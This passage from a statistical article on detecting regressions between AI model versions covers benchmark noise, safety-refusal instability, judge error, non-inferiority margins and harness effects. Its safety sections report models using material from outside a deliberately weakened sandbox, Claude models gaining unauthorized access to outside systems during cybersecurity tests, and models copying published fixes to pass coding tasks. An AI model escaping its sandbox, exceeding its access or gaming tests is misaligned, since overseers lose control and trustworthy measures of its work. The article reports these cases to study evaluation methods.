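Of the Llama questions that the baseline answered correctly at most two times in ten, 163 became reliably better and none became reliably worse. Of those it answered correctly at least eight times in ten, 105 became reliably worse and none became reliably better. These counts are not enough to conclude that the update helped with hard questions and hurt performance on questions the model had answered well.

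Part of this pattern is regression to the mean: an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one if luck contributed to it. (The term is unrelated to regressions in software.) Suppose model C, whose values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, answers each question ten times. If it gets a question right x times, its expected success rate on the next run is (x + 1)/12. Questions with ten right answers will average about 9.2 in the next ten attempts, and questions with none will average about 0.8. A team that tracked only the questions with perfect scores would see accuracy fall by about 8 percentage points, even though the model hadn't changed.

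The exclusions exaggerate the pattern. A question that the baseline always missed stayed in the analysis only if the candidate got it right at least once, so every such question that stayed showed an improvement.

A team can avoid regression to the mean by sorting the questions with one set of baseline answers and measuring the change with another. A list of the 20 questions with the biggest drops needs the same precaution, because some questions are there by bad luck and will recover on a rerun. A developer could mistake that recovery for the effect of a fix.

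Grouping by subject is safer because the subjects don't depend on the scores. Llama 3.1's score fell in physics and Qwen 3's fell in law, while each model improved in its other three subjects. The pattern of changes differed significantly between subjects (p < 0.001), but the evidence that Qwen got worse at law is weaker. It had 0.80 gains for every loss there. If a quarter of the changed questions were about law, Qwen had about 62 gains and 78 losses, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.10.

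### Controlling false discoveries

At the 5% threshold, even a correct test would flag about 100 of 2,000 unchanged questions. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, mentioned earlier for commits, keeps the false discovery rate (the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions) below a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ (k/m) × q

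and flags the k questions with the smallest p-values. Suppose ten questions have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and five above 0.2. With q = 0.05, the fourth value is below its limit of 0.020 but the fifth is above its limit of 0.025, so the procedure flags four questions. An uncorrected test would flag five, and the Bonferroni correction two.

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) applied this to three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered 900 questions, 50 times each, from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following instructions). A question counted as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was significant under Fisher's test with a false discovery rate of 5%.

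| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Gains and losses occurred together in every row, and also when Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4 directly with Sol. This is much better evidence than Cacioli's, and comes from models that companies were using. When Xu and Wu shuffled the individual answers, the 95th percentile of the share of changed questions was 0%. This was expected, because the procedure rarely flags anything when no question has changed. It doesn't guarantee that every flagged change is real, and about three of the 66 questions flagged in the first row could be false alarms.

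The shares would be lower on most popular benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose these three for having many questions that the models got right only some of the time. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond had too few such questions. Xu and Wu also tested the models one after another over two weeks, so a change in OpenAI's service during that time could look like a difference between versions. Alternating the models would have prevented this, as it does in energy tests.

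Looking at individual answers also helped explain the drop on IFBench. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading, but only 0.04 points below when the grader ignored small formatting differences. A program that needs an exact format would fail more often after the upgrade, though a person reading the answers might not notice.

This precision requires 50 answers per question, and even that many can miss a serious decline. A fall from 25 right answers to 15 has a p-value of about 0.07 before any correction. Testers can collect fewer answers by asking every question a few times, then collecting fresh answers to the questions that seem to have changed and judging those questions only by the fresh answers. This will miss some changed questions whose first answers happened to look normal. Predicting the flips instead of testing for them is difficult. Sheng and Lu tested signals such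 as the model's confidence and the shift in its probabilities between versions, and found none that worked best for every task and update.

### Getting it right every time

A benchmark can also penalize inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as one that asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

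The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. If their errors were spread randomly over all prompts, they would have passed even fewer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was right 97.8% of the time, so with randomly spread errors it would have passed about 70% of families (0.978^16). It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, where a user would run into them repeatedly.

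The family score can reveal regressions that the average hides. Suppose a new version gets one of the 16 answers wrong in each of ten families that the old version always passed. The average falls by less than half a point, but the family score falls by 7 points. The family score is also noisier because it is based on 136 results, and at 86% its standard error is about 3 points. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the published confidence intervals come from resampling whole families, which correctly treats the variants as related.

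Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam is therefore a poor way to compare one of those five with its successor, because it leaves out many prompts that the old version always got right, the ones where a negative flip could occur. Comparing two later versions avoids this problem.

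### What to publish with each version

The most useful addition to an average score is a breakdown of how results on individual questions changed. From GPT-5.4 to 5.5 on SuperGPQA, Xu and Wu found that 8.2% of questions became reliably better, 5.0% became reliably worse, 77.0% stayed practically the same, and 9.8% gave no clear result. The developer should give these figures as percentages of the whole benchmark, and state the number of answers per question and the smallest change that counts as better or worse. If there is only one answer per question, the developer can publish the losses and gains between versions next to those from rerunning the unchanged baseline.

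Customers can judge their own risk better from a breakdown by subject than from the overall average, provided the developer chose the subjects before seeing the results and gives a confidence interval for each. For easy tasks that people expect to work every time, the share of questions the model always gets right is worth publishing too.

Before listing a question as broken, a developer should confirm the result with fresh answers and a few rewordings. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models on 2,365 science questions in 32 prompt formats that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of examples. Question difficulty measured with a single format had a reliability of at most 0.65. Cacioli's reliabilities were above 0.96, but they came from repeating the same prompt.

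Developers could also publish the graded answers, so customers can compare versions on the questions closest to their own work. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page does this for 19 models and 1,792 questions, but only 39% of the entries are filled in. If the gaps were random, two models would share only about 270 questions for a paired comparison. When the questions have to stay secret, a developer can still publish the results under anonymous question numbers that stay the same across versions.

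## What changes when the benchmark measures safety?

A safety benchmark counts bad answers instead of good ones, such as answers that comply with harmful requests. The same statistics apply, but four things differ. Failures are usually rare, so even a large benchmark contains few of them. It is often debatable whether an answer is harmful, and many evaluators use a judge model to decide. Missing a regression may do far more harm than a false alarm. A single very bad answer can also matter more than the average, because an attacker may need only one.

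### Refusals that change from run to run

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled the 70,080 answers as refusals, partial help or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts that flipped, meaning that the five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label.

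| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These rates are higher than the flip rate between two runs because five answers have more chances to differ than two. If a model gives partial help with a prompt 10% of the time and otherwise refuses, the prompt has a 41% chance of flipping within five runs but only 18% within two. Many flips were also between refusal and partial help. Across all 20 answers, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped. The average fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted it as compliance.

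Answers to requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of these 112 prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. This was true of 22% of the prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark's noise therefore depends heavily on how many borderline requests it includes.

Larsen warns that two evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This risk is real for a single prompt but much smaller for the overall score. Llama 3.1 8B complied in about 6% of its answers. With 876 prompts, random variation in the answers gives that rate a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points, so two runs should rarely differ by more than about 2 points, though that is still a third of the rate itself.

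### Noise from the judge

The judge alone caused some of the flips at temperature zero. Larsen looked at prompts for which a model's five answers were byte-identical, so only the judge could have changed the label. The judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. It therefore accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero.

The true number is probably higher, because this check leaves out the 722 prompts where Qwen's wording varied. If the judge was equally inconsistent on those, it caused about 51 of the 81 flips, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only nine cases. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of 45. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

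Changing the judge between versions can distort a comparison more than a noisy judge can. Larsen had both Claude and Llama 3.1 70B label answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 answers, but mainly because most answers were obvious refusals. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one judge labeled as compliance, both judges labeled only 1,417 that way. The compliance rate was 5.6% with the Llama judge and 8.3% with Claude. A developer who switched from the Llama judge to Claude would see the measured compliance rate rise by 2.7 points even if every answer stayed the same. To avoid this, the developer has to grade the baseline's answers again whenever the judge or its instructions change.

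A judge's mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless answers. It will report a harmful answer rate of 1.9%, and more than half of the answers it flags will be harmless. People can correct these errors by reading all the flagged answers, since few are flagged. Finding the harmful answers that the judge missed is harder, because they are scattered among thousands of harmless ones.

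### What zero failures can show

If a model fails on a random prompt with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all n prompts in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 prompts, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts has a 74% chance of a perfect score on 300.

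Comparing two versions takes even more data. If the baseline has no failures on 300 prompts and the candidate has four, McNemar's test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/2⁴, or 0.06. The candidate would need a fifth failure to reach significance. Detecting a doubling of the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power takes about 23,500 prompts per version. These prompts all have to be different, since repeated runs don't reduce data noise.

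### Telling 3.1% from 3.3%

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a test that places a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and records whether it uses material from outside. The rates were 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, gives the number of scenarios as more than 1,800 and adds a rate of 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. (Siren is a separate test with different scenarios and rates.)

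For two rates p1 and p2, the number of independent scenarios per model that gives 80% power at the 5% threshold is about

N = 7.85 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

The table applies this formula to each model's difference from Mythos 5.2. The last column gives the p-value for 1,800 independent scenarios per model.

| Model | Rate | Scenarios needed | p with 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | about 120,000 | 0.73 |
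| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | about 1,500 | 0.002 |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | about 20 | below 0.00001 |

The improvement since Mythos 5 is clear, but the test can't rank Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Their rates correspond to about 56 and 59 failures in 1,800 scenarios. Comparing the two models scenario by scenario wouldn't help. Even if Opus 5.5 failed in all 56 scenarios where Mythos 5.2 failed and in three others, the one-sided p-value would be 1/8.

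The result for Sonnet 5.5 depends on how independent the scenarios are. Suppose they were variations on 30 basic situations, with 60 versions of each and a correlation of 0.05 within each group. The inflation factor would be 1 + 59 × 0.05, or about 4, so the test would be about as informative as 450 independent scenarios. The p-value for Sonnet 5.5 would then rise from 0.002 to about 0.13.

### When the worst case matters more than the average

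Suppose version A complies every time with 2% of harmful prompts and always refuses the rest, while version B complies with each prompt 2% of the time. Both have an average compliance rate of 2%. But someone who tries each prompt 50 times will get a harmful answer to 2% of the prompts from version A and 64% from version B (1 − 0.98^50).

In Larsen's experiment, the model complied at least once in 20 answers for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. For half of those, an attacker should need about two tries on average. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, because the majority label of three matches the majority of all 20 for 95% of prompts. But the majority is the wrong thing to measure for safety, because an attacker can ask again after a refusal. If a model complies with a prompt 30% of the time, three answers will usually have a majority of refusals.

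An evaluator can instead estimate how often k tries would produce at least one harmful answer. If c of n recorded answers to a prompt were harmful, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 2 of 20 answers to a prompt are harmful, the estimated chance of at least one harmful answer in five tries is 45%. The average of this estimate over all prompts can rise between versions even when the compliance rate doesn't.

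Some failures are so serious that a single one matters even if every other run went well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a setup error had left connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases, or roughly one per 47,000 transcripts. If that were the failure rate, a benchmark of 1,000 such tests would have about a 2% chance of including at least one case.

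Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. For failures this rare, searching records for warning signs is far more practical than estimating an average, and an outlier filter would discard the cases that matter.

### Requiring evidence that harm did not rise

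Suppose releasing a more harmful version would be 20 times as bad as delaying a sound one. The developer should then hold a candidate back whenever the probability that it is worse exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A developer who relies on an ordinary significance test does almost the opposite, releasing the candidate unless there is strong evidence of a regression. A small benchmark rarely provides such evidence, so a developer who tests less will find fewer regressions.

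A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The developer first sets a margin M, the smallest increase in harm that would be unacceptable. The candidate passes only if

d + 1.645 × SE < M

where d is the observed increase in the harm rate and SE is its standard error. The left side is the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

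Suppose harm rose by 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.8. An ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.27, so there is no significant regression. But the upper bound is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.8, or 1.8 points, which exceeds a margin of 1 point, so the candidate fails. The observed increase is halfway between zero and the margin, so the data fit no change and a 1-point rise equally well.

The next table shows how often a version passes each test when the margin is 1 point. The prompt counts apply if the prompts are independent and the harm rate is about 3%.

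| Standard error | Prompts per version | Unchanged version passes non-inferiority test | Version 1 point worse passes it | Version 1 point worse passes ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 900 | 35% | 5% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 3,600 | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 14,600 | almost 100% | 5% | below 0.1% |

With 900 prompts, the ordinary test misses 65% of versions that are 1 point worse, while the non-inferiority test blocks 65% of versions that are no worse. When there is too little data, using the ordinary test therefore leaves the burden on the people affected by the extra harm. Using the non-inferiority test shifts it to the developer, who can reduce it by collecting more data.

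### Who sets the margin?

Strict margins can block sound versions. With a margin of 0.1 points instead of 1, a test needs 100 times as many prompts, or about 360,000, to give an unchanged version an 80% chance of passing. Testing many kinds of harm separately makes it even harder to pass. If an unchanged version has an 80% chance of passing in each of 16 areas, and the results are independent, it has only a 3% chance of passing in all of them.

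Blocking a version can also keep a more harmful one in use. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on most alignment measures over Sonnet 4.6, with a few minor regressions. A rule that rejected any regression would have left customers with Sonnet 4.6. It makes more sense to set strict margins for the few harms hardest to undo, and looser ones for the rest.

Developers normally make these decisions themselves, though they have a commercial interest in releasing the new version. At a minimum, they should publish the margin before they see the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's published tests, makes a similar complaint about the biological risk assessment. The scores rose modestly without triggering the next risk threshold, and Mowshowitz wanted to know how high they would have had to be to trigger it. An outside evaluator or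 a regulator could set the margins for the most serious harms, while a business customer could set its own for the requests it expects.

The margin's unit also matters. With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, a model whose harm rate rose from 0.01% to 0.4%, a 40-fold increase, could still pass if the benchmark were large enough. For rare harms, a limit on the ratio of the new rate to the old one is safer, although it takes many more prompts to test.

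A margin applied only between consecutive versions also allows gradual decline. Six successive versions could each raise harm by 0.5 points and pass a 1-point test, for a total increase of 3 points. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, for the same reason that Hedenskog stopped using the previous test as the baseline. A second margin should limit refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would pass any test of harm.

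### Small declines in system cards

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and vary widely in detail. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes Google's 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro as a brief overview that mentioned many tests without giving the results. He also found several such omissions in Anthropic's much longer card.

*GPT 5.5*, by Mowshowitz, reports that scores on a test OpenAI does not describe exactly fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. The drop is unlikely to be noise, even though no confidence interval or number of prompts is given. If each answer simply passes or fails, a score of 99.8% requires at least 400 answers, because a single failure among fewer would give 99.7% or less. With 400 answers, failures would have risen from 1 to about 15, which has a p-value below 0.001 if the answers are independent.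 However, Mowshowitz considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test, and GPT-5.2 had scored 97.1%. With 400 answers, the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 would be well within the noise.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a ± value with most of its safety percentages. It also includes new results for older models, so that changes to the tests don't distort the comparison. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73) of harmful requests, compared with 97.09% (± 0.20) for Claude Mythos 5. If the ± values are 95% intervals, the 95% interval for the decline is 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points. If they are standard errors, that interval is wider, but the decline is still statistically significant.

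Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's harmless rate as "somewhat below" that of recent models. By the same figures, harmful responses rose from 2.9% to 5.3%, an increase of more than 80%. Anthropic attributes most of the gap with another recent model, Claude Opus 5, to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details, and the grading was deliberately strict about this. With the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website, Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 99.53%, almost the same as Fable 5's 99.54%. Customers who build their own products on the model don't get those instructions automatically.

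The intervals are least useful near 100%. For single requests about child safety, the card reports a harmless rate of 99.90% (± 0.15) for Fable 5.1, so the interval extends above 100%. Several perfect scores have no interval, although the rule of three would provide one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also describes some small declines in words, calling the harmless rate "slightly lower" than Opus 5's and the election integrity results lower "but within the margin of error". The second phrase means only that noise could explain the decline.

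In the child safety conversations reported in the Fable 5.1 card, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 84% (± 6) and Mythos 5 in 89% (± 5), a difference Anthropic also describes as within the margin of error. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error of the 5-point difference is about 4 points, and the upper bound for the increase in inappropriate responses is 11.6 points. The result is therefore compatible with no change, but also with the rate of inappropriate responses doubling from 11% to 22%. Anthropic would need about 480 independent conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point increase if nothing had changed.

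## If a difference is significant, did the model cause it?

Repeating a test averages out random error, which moves each result up or down by chance, but it doesn't remove systematic error, which shifts all of one version's results in the same direction. Suppose two versions are equally good, but the evaluator has shortened the time limit since testing the baseline, which lowers the candidate's score by 2 points. With 500 questions and a standard error of 2.2 points, as in the earlier example, the difference will be significant at the 5% threshold about 15% of the time. With 15,000 different questions, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the difference will almost always be significant, so the extra data makes the evaluator more confident in a regression that the time limit caused.

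### Running the baseline again

Energy testers freeze the machine's settings, run the baseline and candidate in shuffled order, and set aside tests that the commit changed. AI evaluators can do the same. The settings to freeze include the system prompt, the amount of reasoning the model may do, the time and output limits, the hardware, the judge, and the harness, which is the software that passes the benchmark's tasks to the model and builds its prompts.

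A stored baseline score is risky even if the evaluator thinks nothing has changed. Comparing a new candidate with an old score mixes two differences:

candidate now − baseline then = (candidate now − baseline now) + (baseline now − baseline then)

The model's effect is the difference between the candidate's score and the baseline's score when both are run under the same conditions. Suppose the baseline scored 80% in June. In December, the candidate scores 77% and the baseline, run again, scores 77.5%. If the benchmark is large enough that noise is negligible, the model accounts for 0.5 points of the 3-point drop. The other 2.5 come from something else that changed since June, perhaps the harness.

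The order of the runs matters too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it did not measure the effect. An evaluator who runs the baseline at night and the candidate at noon could mistake the effect of server load for a regression.

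Alternating the versions prevents this. Running them in the order baseline, candidate, candidate, baseline also cancels a steady drift. If each run scores 1 point lower than the one before, the baseline's two runs lose 0 and 3 points and the candidate's lose 1 and 2, so both versions lose 1.5 points on average. An evaluator can also send each question to both versions within a few minutes, choosing at random which version gets it first.

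An evaluator can't rerun the baseline once the provider has retired it, but can still have the current judge regrade the baseline's saved answers, which removes any effect of a changed judge. The evaluator can also keep an open model on its own hardware and run it with every evaluation, much as MongoDB uses canary tests. If the open model's score falls as well, the harness or the judge has probably changed. If it stays the same, the provider's servers could still be the cause, since the open model doesn't use them.

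### How memory limits change a coding score

When an agent writes and runs programs, its score also depends on the computer those programs run on. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

The benchmark specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but stopped any that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system allowed short spikes. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The table shows three of them.

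| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| As specified | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the memory limit removed almost two-thirds of the errors but raised the score only slightly, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then added almost 4 points to the score, although errors fell by only 1.6 points, so most of the gain came from attempts that would not have crashed. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages or run demanding tests, which made the benchmark easier.

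Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit for each task, far enough apart to prevent needless crashes but close enough that the scores at both differ only by noise. It considers a limit of three times the specified resources reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2.0. But a p-value of 0.40 is weak evidence that tripling the resources has no effect. A 2-point difference with that p-value has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true effect could be almost 7 points. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which they say has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

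The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and scores rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no p-value. Random variation between attempts could produce a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so the steady rise with each increase in memory is better evidence of an effect than the total gain.

Using the same limit for both versions prevents an unfair comparison, but the result may hold only for that limit. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models first install a standard set of data science packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models do the calculation with Python's built-in functions and succeed. If a new version switched to the packages, its score would fall under a tight limit but might not change under a generous one. Customers with small machines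 would see a real regression, so the limit in the test should resemble theirs.

Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. A developer comparing two of its own versions can be more confident in small gaps, because it controls both setups and can reserve hardware for the test.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports results for two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The adapted harness uses the provider's features for managing long conversations, including one that preserves the model's private reasoning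 between requests.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Comparing GPT-6's score on the adapted harness with GPT-6.2's score on the standard one would show a drop of almost 30 points, even though GPT-6.2 scored at least as high as GPT-6 on both harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% score, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it required the adapted harness. Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% score from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

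The same mistake can exaggerate progress. The results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column without naming the harness. GPT-5.6 got its score on the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement under equal conditions was about 55 points, not 92.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

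OpenAI has an interest in the setup that gives higher scores, but it also uses these settings in its own products, so they better predict what its customers will experience. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions. Either harness can reveal a regression if both versions are run on it, though a score of 99.9% on the adapted harness leaves little room for improvement.

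The harness can also determine how much the reasoning setting matters. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low. On the adapted one, it scored at least 98% at all three. Lowering the setting from highest to medium would look like a 24-point regression on the standard harness but have almost no effect on the adapted one. These figures are uncertain because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result. This also makes it hard to tell how much of GPT-6.2's 7.6-point gain on the standard harness is noise.

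### Tasks that are broken

Even under identical conditions, a score can fall because the benchmark is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audits the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents change real software projects and automated tests check the result. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and confirmed 200 (27.4% of all 731 tasks). Experienced software engineers, five per task, identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

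Some tests require details that the task never mentions. Others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Some task descriptions leave out requirements or mislead the model.

An overly strict test can produce a false regression. Suppose the tests for 15 tasks accept only one function name, which the instructions don't give. The baseline happens to use that name, while the candidate uses an equally good one. If nothing else changes, the candidate's score falls by 2 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.00003 in McNemar's test. The difference would recur on every rerun, even though the candidate is no worse at programming.

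Broken tasks can also hide a regression. Suppose 30% of tasks pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. A candidate that is 5 points worse on the remaining tasks will drop only 3.5 points overall, and detecting the smaller drop takes about twice as many tasks.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes could come from weak tests and others from copied solutions. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on this benchmark retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, though some of that drop may come from losing access to legitimate documentation.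 According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because models copied solutions.

A new version that stopped looking up published fixes could therefore lose up to 14 points on the unprotected benchmark, even if it had become more honest and no worse at programming.

Repairing a benchmark creates a different problem. Like a commit that changes the tests, it makes scores from before and after the change incomparable. For version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) lists changes to 28 tasks, some of which no model had solved before. Version 4.0 also removed tasks that had become too easy. If a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and the developers remove 20 tasks that it always solves, its score falls to 50% (40 of 80) even though the model hasn't changed.

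The evaluator can run both versions on the new benchmark or compare them only on the tasks that stayed the same. Missing tasks can also affect the comparison. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure issues. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

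### When every correct answer is yes

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, or from 488 correct answers to 12. Noise can't explain a difference that large. Many people took the drop as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

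Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that can't identify primes would score 100% on this test if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". They therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, leaving out those with easily spotted factors below 30. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The March version often listed the possible factors but didn't carry out the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the default answer had changed and that there was no evidence of lost ability.

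In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues reported a fall from 84% to 51%. If half the numbers in that test were prime, a model would get about 51% by always answering "composite". The 84% is harder to explain by a default answer alone, because if the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have recognized about 70% of the composites. This is compatible with its failure on the harder composites, since many others, such as even numbers, are easy to recognize. But the fall to 51% suggests that the June version had stopped using even the simple clues, at least with this prompt.

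Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in programming, where the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% on 50 problems. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the test submitted the whole answer as a program. For the later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text around the code and retested it. Far more of the June answers then passed, which means that much of the drop came from the format rather than worse code.

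Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They acknowledge that losing either can hurt users about equally. A company whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly would have had a serious regression in June, though removing the formatting marks would have fixed it. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model lost an ability should vary the prompt, accept harmless differences in format, and balance the correct answers. In a yes-or-no test, this means reporting accuracy separately for questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no.

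### Hosted models that change without a new version

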